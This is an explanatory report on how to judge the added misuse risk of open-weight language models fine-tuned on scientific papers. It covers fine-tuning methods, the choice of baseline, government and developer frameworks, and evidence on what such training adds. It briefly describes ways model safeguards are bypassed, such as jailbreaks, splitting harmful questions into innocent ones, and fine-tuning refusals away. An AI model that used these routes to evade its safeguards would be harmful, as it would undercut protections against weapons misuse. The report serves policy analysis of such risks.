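# Assessing the marginal risk of open-weight language models fine-tuned on scientific literature

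## Open weights, fine-tuning and the two kinds of scientific model

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Laboratories, hospitals and hobbyists take such a model (the base model), train it further on the writings of one field, such as chemistry (domain fine-tuning), and often publish the result (a derived model). Most derived models do routine work such as sorting abstracts, answering questions about software or drafting simulation code. But knowledge of biology or chemistry can also help someone make a weapon, so governments and developers want to know how much a given release adds to what people could already do. This addition is called marginal risk.

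### Weights and their release

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The weights hold everything the model retains from training. For practical purposes, the model is a file of weights and a short program to run it. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Compressed to four bits each, a process called quantisation, they take up 3.5 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary laptop.

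Developers choose how much of a model to release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list the options from least to most open in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis overseen by nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. At the least open level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next levels, people can use it through an app, then through a programming interface, then fine-tune it on the company's servers. The two most open levels are downloadable weights, and weights released with training data and code. People often loosely call models with downloadable weights "open source", though most developers who publish the weights withhold the training data and code. Users can still fine-tune these models, because the weights alone are enough for that.

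Publishing a model's weights has three consequences, according to a 2024 report by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. People can adapt the model in ways its developer never planned, with far less skill and computing power than it takes to train one from scratch. The developer can no longer control or see what users do with it. And users can run the model on their own machines, without sending data to the developer. The second and third consequences are really one property, because running the model locally keeps a hospital's patient records inside the building and also keeps the developer from noticing misuse.

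A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterwards, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A hosting site can delete its own copy but not the copies people have already downloaded. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution. Open models are also harder to fix after release, because a corrected version reaches only the people who install it, whereas the provider of a closed model can update it for every user at once.

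Deletion still has some value. Bengio and colleagues regard it as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones. NTIA observes that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, so there is an operator to receive a takedown request. A model with a trillion weights fills about two terabytes and is hard to hide or to run at home. The typical derived model in biomedicine has 7 or 8 billion weights, and models of that size have no equivalent point of control.

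### Fitting a general model to a science

Four common methods turn a general model into a scientific one, and three of them change the weights. Here *θ* denotes the weights and *p*<sub>θ</sub> denotes the probabilities the model computes with them.

Continued pretraining resumes a model's original training on different text, in this case scientific papers. For each token in the papers, it adjusts the weights to raise the probability *p*<sub>θ</sub>(next token | the text so far), as the original training did with web pages and books. This makes the field's terms, facts and phrasing more probable. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the medical branch of this work, also uses the method's other common name, domain-adaptive pretraining.

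Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of a question *q* and a good answer *a*. It adjusts the weights to raise *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *q*), so that the model responds to requests as the examples do. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example answers. The model produces attempts, a program or a judge scores each one, and training adjusts the weights to raise the average score.

Retrieval changes the model's input but not its weights *θ*. A search program finds relevant documents *d* and gives them to the model with the question *q*, and the model computes *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *q*, *d*). *Lit2Vec* (2026) describes a collection of chemistry papers, legally screened for reuse, that people can search in this way without training anything.

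Real projects combine these routes. *MDAgent2* (2026) describes using three in turn to train a model for molecular dynamics, the computer simulation of how atoms and molecules move. Its developers first continued pretraining on a corpus about the subject, mixed with general text to preserve the model's ordinary language ability. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers, again with general material mixed in and a few samples of simulation code, before finishing with reinforcement learning.

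A much smaller effort can also produce a derived model. *Benchmarking Resource-Efficient LLMs for Research Topic Ontology Generation in the Biomedical Field* (2026) fine-tuned five compact open models to map how biomedical research topics relate to one another. The models, all quantised to four bits, included a Llama with 3 billion weights and a Gemma with 9 billion. The paper used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. The adapted matrix is *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*, where *r* is the width of the thin matrices and *α* is a scaling factor. If *W* measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With *r* at 16, the thin matrices hold about 131,000, under one per cent of that, which is a large part of why a university group can now do fine-tuning that once took a company.

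### Models that write prose and models that write molecules

A language model fine-tuned on scientific literature reads and writes prose, sometimes with code or formulas. People use it to explain, summarise and extract information, and to plan. Besides the molecular-dynamics model, current examples include MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma, and PRSGPT and BioStarsGPT, the two models in *An Empirical Analysis of Fine-Tuning Large Language Models on Bioinformatics Literature* (2026). Another is AstroSage-70B, which answers questions about astronomy. It appears in *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 28 disciplines that finds a general shift towards specialised models. Researchers disagree about how much the extra training improves these models.

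PMC-LLaMA (2023) was an early attempt to adapt Meta's first LLaMA to biomedical papers. BioMistral (2024) did the same with a Mistral model, and ChemLLM (2024) was a chat model for chemistry. All three use base models that are old and weak by 2026 standards, but researchers still cite them and some still run them. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026), for example, cites the first two.

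Biological design models differ from language models in that they are trained on DNA, RNA or protein data and produce sequences, structures or predictions about them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes the main ones. Evo 2 was trained on roughly nine trillion base pairs of DNA from all domains of life. It can generate stretches of DNA a million letters long, but it cannot answer a question in English or explain a paper. ESM3 produced a working green fluorescent protein, a standard glowing marker in cell biology, that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known relative. RFdiffusion generates protein structures to fit a stated function. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designs proteins that bind to a chosen target, and across seven targets their measured binding was 3 to 300 times stronger than earlier methods achieved.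 Drug and enzyme designers use such tools.

Some chemical models read a molecule written as a line of characters and return a list of numbers, from which chemists predict properties such as solubility. The encoders that accompany *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* (2026) are of this kind, and their weights are free to download, so an "open-weight chemistry model" is not necessarily a chatbot. Generative chemistry models propose new molecules or reactions. *Speaking the Language of Science* (2026) presents one that covers seven kinds of scientific object, from antibodies and small molecules to materials. The paper describes the model's training as continued pretraining followed by supervised fine-tuning, terms that developers of literature models also use. Readers can therefore infer little about the kind of model from the name of its training method, and more from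 its training data.

Most derived models clearly belong to one of the two kinds, but some are harder to classify. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) describes ether0, which began as a general Mistral model with 24 billion weights. After reinforcement learning on scored chemistry tasks, it reasons through problems in words and answers many of them with a molecule, but it no longer holds a conversation. BioReason feeds a numerical encoding of DNA into a language model. General-purpose agents can also operate design tools for a user. Bengio and colleagues expect this to make the tools more accessible to less skilled people, but they find little research on how much more.

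### Who does what, and why

The use of a derived model involves four parties, as BioMistral shows. Mistral AI, the base developer, trained a general model and published its weights. Labrak and colleagues, a group of academic researchers, fine-tuned it for medicine and published the resulting weights. Hugging Face, the largest hosting site for such files, stores the fine-tuned model and provides it to anyone who requests it. The fourth party is the user. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), for example, ran BioMistral and 21 other open-weight models on premises in June 2026.

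That study also records each model's licence and access terms. The Qwen, Mistral and BioMistral files were free to download under permissive licences. Llama, Gemma and the medical models derived from them had custom licences that users had to accept, and Hugging Face also required an access request for several of them. A base developer's terms can therefore also apply to models that others derive from its own. Such terms do not stop people who are willing to break them, and Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm.

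The fine-tuner can also be the model's only user, as when a laboratory fine-tunes a model for its own instruments and uploads nothing. This is common, and it leaves no release whose added risk could be assessed. Ferdinan and colleagues score each discipline from 0 to 3 for the methods and training datasets that researchers have built for specialised reasoning models. The life sciences average 2.17 when all resources are counted and 1.89 when only public ones are.

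Scientists have ordinary reasons to want models they can run themselves. One is cost. Nagle and Yue, whose work MIT Sloan describes, note that whoever runs an open model pays only for the computing power. Another is privacy, since a clinic may have no right to send records to an outside company, and a firm may not want to disclose its unpublished compounds. Tse and colleagues add that open models can be used in places without reliable internet and for specialised professional tasks that a large developer would never address.

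Reproducibility may matter more to scientists than to anyone else. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) reports that nearly a hundred academic papers relied on Codex, a closed code-writing model from OpenAI. When OpenAI withdrew it, nobody could repeat many of the experiments in those papers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that many inferences from language model experiments rest on assumptions that researchers can check only when the weights are open. A *Nature* article from September 2024, excerpted in Slashdot's *Forget ChatGPT*, already gave cost, confidentiality and reproducibility as the reasons for running small models on a laptop.

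Some of these benefits do not depend on publishing the derived model. A laboratory that downloads an open base model and fine-tunes it gets the low cost, privacy and offline use whether or not it shares the result. Publishing the derived model lets others check the work or avoid repeating it. These benefits matter to science, and they are the ones to weigh against any risk that publication adds.

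That risk is hard to measure because the existing tools were built for other models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows the field's usual division of AI systems relevant to biological weapons into large language models and biological design tools. Frameworks for large language models focus on the most capable ones. Tse and colleagues limit theirs to open general-purpose models whose abilities in risky fields approach or match the best available, and NTIA gives models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as an example of what falls outside the class it assessed. Specialists have developed different safeguards for biological design tools, partly because, as Chan and colleagues argue, the techniques used to control a chatbot's behavior transfer poorly to a model of DNA.

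An 8-billion-parameter model tuned on chemistry papers fits neither case. It answers in prose, as the frontier models do, but it is far smaller, and its last round of training took place outside the company that built and tested the base model. It is as specialised as a design model, but it specialises in what chemists have written and may never have processed a molecular dataset. It is unclear whether methods made to assess the other two kinds of model give accurate results for this one.

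## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The marginal risk of a release depends as much on the baseline, meaning the existing tools it is compared with, as on the new model. Several baselines are reasonable, and a model fine-tuned on chemistry papers can appear to clearly add risk relative to one but none relative to another, even though its test scores are the same.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed a definition of marginal risk that US officials soon adapted. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which open foundation models (large general-purpose models with public weights) increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. The definition covers only deliberate misuse, so it excludes harm from a medical model that gives a patient bad advice. It also leaves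 open the choice of baseline, and a closed frontier model is a very different baseline from a search engine. For a fine-tuned model, the base model is a more obvious baseline than either, because anyone can already download it.

### Six steps, and what the biosecurity work lacked

Kapoor and colleagues borrowed from threat modelling in computer security and set out six steps for analysing any kind of misuse.

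1. Threat: analysts name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. A lone amateur and a state programme have different resources.
2. Existing risk: they establish how much of this misuse happens, or could happen, without open models.
3. Existing defences: they describe the technical and legal obstacles already in place. In biology these include the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.
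4. Evidence of added risk: they compare the open model with what existed before. A model that only repeats what Wikipedia contains duplicates an existing risk. Analysts may also compare open release with a more restricted one, but then they have to test the safeguards of the restricted version and not simply assume that they work.
5. Ease of defence: they estimate how defenders could respond to the new risk, sometimes with the same models.
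6. Uncertainty: they state their assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve or how quickly attackers will adopt them.

The paper applied these steps to seven published studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The biosecurity example was a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues on whether releasing the weights of future models would give many people access to pandemic agents. It clearly identified the threat that people without training might obtain dangerous pathogens. But it did not explain how such people might proceed without a language model, or compare the model with information on the internet. It described some existing obstacles, such as the scarcity of people with the necessary skills, but left out controls on raw materials and on benchtop DNA synthesisers. It treated the safeguards of closed models as effective without considering jailbreaks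 (prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse) or fine-tuning. It also proposed legal liability and insurance as defences without evidence that either would work.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that the study did not examine whether fine-tuning on biological information could make the models of the time useful for causing a novel pandemic. If it could, marginal risk would be higher than a test of the released model could show.

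Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. Such a study cannot establish either added risk or safety on its own. They cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve access to the relevant information compared with the internet, but those models are now several generations old.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases in full. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers have had such tools for years and defenders can use the new models too. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged it considerable, partly because people with no technical skill can use derived models that someone else has fine-tuned on a particular person and published. They considered it infeasible to stop the spread of the general image models, some of which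 run on a phone, but feasible to act against the distribution of the tailored ones. A derived model can therefore carry a risk that its base model does not, and can be easier to control. The analogy with biology is limited, since an image does harm as soon as someone shares it, whereas a text about chemistry does none until someone acts on it in a laboratory.

The six steps are not a rule for releasing models, because they include no method for weighing risk against benefit and cover only kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of.

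### How the US government used the idea

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) made marginal risk a test for policy. It calls a model "dual-use" if it is powerful enough to be useful across many fields and could also do serious harm. Its *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must be greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technologies, including search engines and smaller AI models. And it must come from future releases, beyond any risk from weights already in circulation.

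Under these conditions, a chemistry model with 8 billion parameters is too small to be tested, so it becomes part of the baseline against which NTIA measures larger models. If small derived models turned out to be dangerous, the larger ones would look safer by comparison, and the test would not measure the risk from the small ones.

NTIA also recognised that evidence for restricting a model may appear only after its release, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. This is less of a problem for derived models, because the base model is already available and the developer can test both models before publishing the derived one.

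NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter considered whether open models would lower the barrier to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for people without expertise. It acknowledged that technical understanding of how well different safeguards work was limited. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to collect evidence, build the capacity to respond, and keep the option of restricting certain classes of model later. So little evidence could meet all three conditions that almost any application of the test in 2024 would have led to the same advice.

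### A formula for added risk

A simple formula makes the assumptions explicit. Let *B* stand for the tools people already have and *m* for the new model. For each type of actor *a*, let *N*<sub>a</sub> be the number of attempts over some period, *P*<sub>a</sub> the chance that an attempt succeeds with a given set of tools, and *H*<sub>a</sub> the harm from a success. The added risk is then

Δ*R* = Σ<sub>a</sub> *N*<sub>a</sub> × [*P*<sub>a</sub>(*B* + *m*) − *P*<sub>a</sub>(*B*)] × *H*<sub>a</sub>

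The sum has to include all types of actor, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose amateurs make 100 attempts in a decade and a new model raises their chance of success per attempt from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Trained groups make five attempts, and their chance rises from 1% to 1.2%. The model doubles the amateurs' chance and raises the trained groups' by only a fifth, yet each change adds 0.01 expected successes. Doubling the chance of success may therefore add a trivial risk or a grave one, depending on the original chance and the number of attempts.

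The formula holds attempts and harm fixed. If a model encouraged more people to try, *N*<sub>a</sub> would also change, and the analyst would have to calculate the whole product with and without the model and take the difference.

The term *P*<sub>a</sub>(*B* + *m*) refers to the new model added to the existing tools. People can ignore a tool that does not help them, so if someone uses only the best available model for a whole task, adding a weaker one changes nothing. It might even reduce the chance of success if the person trusts it too much. A weaker model adds risk only if it is cheaper than the better ones, works offline where they do not, avoids monitoring that applies to them, or complements them by being better at some part of the task.

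Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, since serving and fine-tuning the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise. For someone with only a laptop, the baseline is other small models. Unlike a closed model, a derived model can be used offline and without monitoring, but so can its base model. That leaves complementarity as the most likely way for a specialised model to add risk, and it is the hardest to detect in an average score.

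### The same model against four baselines

Suppose a university group fine-tunes an open model on chemistry papers and gives it a broad test of scientific problem-solving, marked out of 100. The base model scores 40 on its own and 47 when a search program supplies it with the same papers. The fine-tuned model scores 48. The best other open model scores 58 and the best closed model 62. All these scores are invented.

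Now suppose the derived model scores 65 on one narrow task within the field, while every other model gets the same score on that task as on the broad test. The table gives the derived model's lead or deficit in points.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Derived model on the broad test (48) | Derived model on the narrow task (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | +8 | +25 |
| Base model with the same papers by retrieval | 47 | +1 | +18 |
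| Best other open model | 58 | −10 | +7 |
| Best closed model | 62 | −14 | +3 |

On the broad test, the derived model beats its base by eight points, or a fifth. Retrieval produces seven of those points, so anyone with the base model and the papers already has nearly all the improvement, and the remaining point could easily be noise. The full gain therefore overstates what the derived model adds for them, though the group would report it as a success and a regulator might read it as a warning. For a person who can also run the best open model, the derived model adds nothing. The fair baseline is the score of whatever the person would otherwise use. That may be 47 for someone with a laptop, and it is 58 for someone who can rent servers and 62 for someone who can get a closed model to answer.

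The conclusion reverses for the narrow task, where the derived model scores 65% and the best open model scores 58%. A person who already has the best open model can use the derived model for this task and keep using the best open model for everything else. If the scores were probabilities of success, which real test scores are not, the chance of completing the task would rise from 58% to 65%. If the task is a necessary step in a larger project, the chance of completing the whole project rises by the same proportion, about 12%. The absolute increase could still be very small. If another necessary step, such as skilled lab work, succeeds only one time in a hundred, the overall chance rises from 0.58% to 0.65%. If there is an easy way around the narrow task, the added risk is close to zero.

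Even a seven-point lead may come from an unfair comparison. If retrieval improved the best open model by seven points, as it did the base model, that model would also score 65 and the derived model would have no lead. When evaluators give papers, search tools or extra training to only one side of a comparison, the difference in scores partly reflects the effort they put into that side.

### What developers compare with

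*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assessed OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss partly by its "differential harm", the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies. The paper gave this measure more weight than earlier OpenAI releases had, because a developer can do little about misuse after publishing a model's weights. Its open baselines were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and its closed baseline was OpenAI's o3. Where possible, it also compared the models with human experts. It concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier.

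Two of the researchers' choices affect this result in opposite directions. They fine-tuned gpt-oss for the hazardous fields but not the rival open models, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what the rivals could do in the worst case. The open baseline was therefore too low, which overstated how much gpt-oss added. For o3, they used a version trained not to refuse, as an upper bound on what an attacker could get from the public version by jailbreaking it or splitting harmful questions into innocent ones. Outsiders did not have that version. If they could not get as much out of the public one, the closed baseline was too high, which understated how much gpt-oss added.

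Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta evaluates a "reference class" of comparable models from Meta and others, which it chooses by expected capabilities, type of release, uses and computing power. It uses the results to anticipate risks and to put its own model's scores in context. The outcome depends on whether Meta's model could "substantially contribute" to one of a list of threat scenarios, not on the reference class. If it could, it needs effective mitigations before deployment, even if a rival model is just as capable.

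Meta uses a different comparison to decide which outcomes to include. An outcome counts as "net new" only if people cannot currently bring it about, at the same scale or cost or with the same kind of actor, using existing tools without general-purpose AI. This baseline excludes all chatbots, open and closed, so a new chatbot does not raise it.

Meta also presumes in its framework that a model stays in the same risk category after a non-material modification, which can include fine-tuning that increases a relevant capability. It requires a new report when changes materially increase capabilities in a relevant field. Meta wrote this rule for its own models and set no numerical threshold for "material". In the invented example, a change from 40 to 48 would probably count as non-material, but it is unclear whether 65 on one task would.

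Tse and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, base the scrutiny of an open release on how it compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them warrants the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring. One that matches them requires standardised evaluation and shared safety guidance, while one well below them needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry. Tse and colleagues separately sort models into green, yellow and red zones by the risk that remains after safeguards. The zone determines whether the developer releases the weights in full, restricts or stages the release, or suspends it.

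The green zone requires the remaining risk to be acceptable both for the base model and for the modified versions that others might make from it. If the base developer applied this condition properly, it has already considered the score of 48, and perhaps the 65 too, so the derived model adds little beyond the risk already accepted. If the base developer tested only the model it released, nobody has considered either score.

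Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies a new American open-weight model, includes sections on biological and chemical weapons, but its headline safety result is that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. Reflection AI describes this as the highest rate among the open-weight models with the best trade-off. The comparison is between models as released. Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier open releases for relying on refusal rates, because a determined attacker can fine-tune a model to stop refusing. A high refusal rate may still deter casual users, but it is weak evidence about the marginal risk from anyone who modifies the model, or from a derived model whose maker has unintentionally changed its behaviour.

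### Many small steps

The main objection to marginal risk is that small increases accumulate. Tse and colleagues, following Bengio and colleagues, warn that successive releases can together produce a substantial increase in risk even when each looks acceptable on its own. Suppose a rule permits any open model that scores no more than 3 points above the best open model already available. If that best model scores 58, the next release may score 61, the one after it 64, and the tenth 88. Each developer could truthfully report an increase of 3 points, although the rule would have blocked a single release that went from 58 to 88.

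A baseline set by the most capable closed models also shifts over time. As those models improve, an open model whose abilities stay the same moves from the strictest tier of scrutiny to the lightest. NTIA warned against such reasoning, saying that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

The risk from specialised models can also accumulate across the steps of a task. If a task has ten necessary steps, each with a 58% chance of success using the best open model, the chance of completing all ten is 0.58<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.4%. Suppose ten groups then publish derived models, each of which raises a different step to 65%. No single release improves the overall chance by more than about 12% in relative terms, and none of the groups need have done anything that looked reckless, but together the releases roughly triple the overall chance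 to 0.65<sup>10</sup>, or 1.3%.

Defenders of marginal analysis can reply that a developer controls only its own release. If a model that scores 58 is already public and can't be recalled, withholding one that scores 61 prevents only the risk those 3 points would add. Holding the new developer responsible for the total risk would block nearly harmless releases because of what others did earlier. This argument is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't establish where a series of small increases should end.

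Another reply is that defences change as well, which is why Kapoor and colleagues made ease of defence a separate step. If suppliers and health agencies strengthen their controls between the first release and the tenth, the same 30 points may lead to less harm than at the start. Tse and colleagues accept the principle, but only if defences actually improve faster than open models and the people who would misuse them. A risk estimate should be reduced only for defences that already exist.

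The most practical answer is to compare each release with both what is available that day and a baseline frozen at an earlier date. Meta's "net new" criterion resembles a frozen baseline, although Meta uses it to select outcomes, not to score releases. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has shifted the appropriate threshold for release. For most derived models, the two comparisons would give the same result. A thousand models that score 48 on everything do not raise a best score of 58, so the objection applies mainly to the few models that are best at something.

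### The dispute over open weights in 2026

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, criticises the Trump administration's new voluntary safety review for apparently excluding open-weight models. This would exempt the highly capable Chinese models that many American companies use, as well as American models from Meta and Reflection AI. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly complains that the decision to release weights rests solely on each developer's judgement, with no shared standards. It also reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models that people have deliberately altered to remove the safeguards.

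This last fact weakens the common reassurance that modifying a model takes skill. Tse and colleagues point out that only one skilled team has to modify the model, because it can publish the result for everyone else to download. In the formula, the release then changes the chance of success for amateurs as well as experts.

Openness also has benefits, which Tse and colleagues take as the starting point for managing its risks. Defenders can run and adapt open models on their own machines when they look for vulnerabilities or respond to an attack. Countries and companies can avoid depending on a handful of suppliers. Kapoor and colleagues add that open developers would find it difficult or impossible to follow rules that hold them responsible for downstream use, since they cannot see that use. They also caution against assuming that closed release is safe, because users have bypassed closed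 models' safeguards too, both by jailbreaking the models and by fine-tuning them through the developer's own interface.

Much of this dispute depends on how well monitoring works. The provider of a closed model can look for patterns of abuse and block accounts, but the developer of an open model cannot. If monitoring stops most dangerous users, their baseline is the best existing open model, which scores 58, and a new open model that scores 61 adds 3 points. If monitoring fails, their baseline is the closed model, which scores 62, and the same release adds nothing. Developers who believe that monitoring works therefore cannot consistently use the closed frontier as the baseline for an open release. Critics who call closed safeguards ineffective have more reason to use that baseline, but they have to accept that closed models already contribute to the risk.

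Some proposals avoid the choice between open and closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), for example, argues for "selective openness", so that decisions made now do not rule out safe openness once models become more capable and harder to govern.

 

*Beyond the Binary* recommends measures for developers and other groups, and Z.AI has already tried one form of selective release with GLM-5.3. The company had vetted security partners test the model first, then broadened access, and released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Staged release does little to reduce the marginal risk of an ordinary derived model, because anyone with the base model and the same papers could repeat the training. It is more useful for a derived model that leads on a narrow task, as long as nobody else has published a similar one.

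## What training on scientific papers adds and removes

It helps to assess the effects of fine-tuning on scientific papers separately for three abilities: recalling facts, solving narrow tasks that a program can score, and carrying out a procedure or working out why it failed. On average, domain fine-tuning has done little for recall, but it has greatly improved performance on some narrow tasks. The evidence on procedures, which matter most to anyone trying to make something, is thin and indirect. Because the effects can differ by ability, evaluators can't assume that a model trained on chemistry papers is more dangerous than its base. Nor can they assume that tests of the base model already cover it because a million papers add little to trillions of tokens of training data.

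### Recalling facts

Medicine offers the best evidence on recall, because each capable new open model tends to get a medical version. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the base models they came from. It extends the group's earlier paper, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024). The models in each pair had the same size and architecture and differed only in the extra medical training. This training consisted mostly of articles from PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, and in some cases included clinical guidelines, exam questions or flashcards.

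To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose the prompt separately for each model, trying up to 110 combinations of format and worked examples. A model's score can change a lot with the wording of the prompt, and a prompt that suits the medical model may not suit its base. The researchers also resampled the test questions 10,000 times to see which differences could be due to chance. None of the papers that introduced the medical models had tested for statistical significance, and the papers on OpenBioLLM, Clinical-Camel and BioMedGPT-LM had not compared them with their base models.

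The table gives the share of comparisons that the medical model won, tied or lost. Each comparison is between one pair of models on one set of questions.

| Questions | Worked examples in the prompt | Medical model better | No significant difference | Base model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | None | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
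| Clinical notes | None | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

Part of the medical models' poorer performance came from the form of their answers. When Jeong and colleagues forced every model to reply with one of the answer letters, the medical models' losses on knowledge questions asked without examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and their wins rose from 9.0% to 16.9%. Some of the models could evidently produce the right answer but had become worse at giving it in the expected form, which a patient user can work around. When the researchers also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test, the medical models did better on knowledge questions, by an average of 1.6%, but not on clinical notes.

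BioMistral was the only medical model to beat its base on knowledge questions with and without examples in the prompt, but its scores were still low because its base was weak. Jeong and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B, a newer general model, outscored both BioMistral and a 70-billion-parameter medical model on a public leaderboard of medical questions. Anyone who wanted medical facts in 2024 would have gained more by downloading a newer general model than a specialised one.

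Experiments on how models learn new facts help to explain these results. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a Google model, PaLM 2-S, on questions about people, places and works. They first put each question to the model many times with varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then varied the proportion of unknown facts in the training data. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than those it could already produce, and as it learned them, it began to get other questions wrong. A simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in its accuracy on test questions:

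accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the fraction of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and *u* is the same for unknown examples. If half the training examples are unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. If training continues until the model has learned them all, the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models acquire most of their facts in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts better.

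A model can also memorise a fact without being able to do much with it. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services to teach five closed models small sets of new facts, some about invented people. After 30 passes through the data, the OpenAI models could repeat the training answers almost perfectly. But the five models averaged only 37% on altered questions about the new facts, and 19% on updates to existing knowledge, such as revised medical guidelines. A model that had memorised two people's weights became no better at judging which of them was heavier. The two Google models lowered these averages because they barely learned the facts. The services also let users adjust only a few training settings, whereas someone with open weights has more freedom.

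More recent work makes fine-tuning look more capable. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on 8,000 facts that the models could already recall and 8,000 that they could not. The Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights learned about 95% of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on other facts it could previously recall fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. A method that penalises drift from the model's earlier answers cut this loss to about two percentage points and taught the new facts almost as well. Forgetting therefore does not reliably limit what fine-tuning can add. However, the 95% was measured on questions the model had trained on, and *FineTuneBench* shows that such a score can be a poor guide to accuracy when the question changes.

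Kaplan and colleagues also found that training a model on new facts about invented names damaged its recall of facts about real names that resembled them. Even a million new facts about random strings of characters did almost no damage. Chemistry papers are full of names that resemble others in the model's earlier training data, so if the result carries over to training on whole papers, the damage would be mostly to the model's knowledge of chemistry.

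Studies from 2026 of models trained on a field's texts report mixed results. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B with its general counterpart on two tests of specialised terms. The medical model did worse on both and was more overconfident about medical terms. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) notes that extra pretraining on a field's texts can make a model worse at predicting text from that field. It also cites work in which training on a well-chosen 1% of a medical dataset worked as well as training on all of it, so the number of papers in a training set is a poor guide to how much a model has gained from them.

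In other cases the training helped. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) reports large gains for models with 7 billion weights after training on German medical text. Those built on Qwen2.5 won about 3.5 times as often as before in head-to-head comparisons with a general Mistral model more than three times their size, although they also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages. This increase does not mean that the small models usually won, because their initial win rate may have been low. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) describes a model with 49 billion weights that trained on about 1.3 million documents related to fusion energy and then on a broad mix of instructions. It improved by nearly 16% over its base on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The improvement came from the papers and the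 instructions together, and finding the best mix of instructions took some work, so it is unclear how much the papers contributed.

The German result and BioMistral fit the explanation that training on a field's texts helps most where the base model is weak. If so, the gain in recall from training on published English-language papers should shrink as base models improve, since their developers have probably trained them on many of the same papers. The fusion model is a reason to be cautious about this explanation, because its base model was not weak.

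### Narrow tasks with a score

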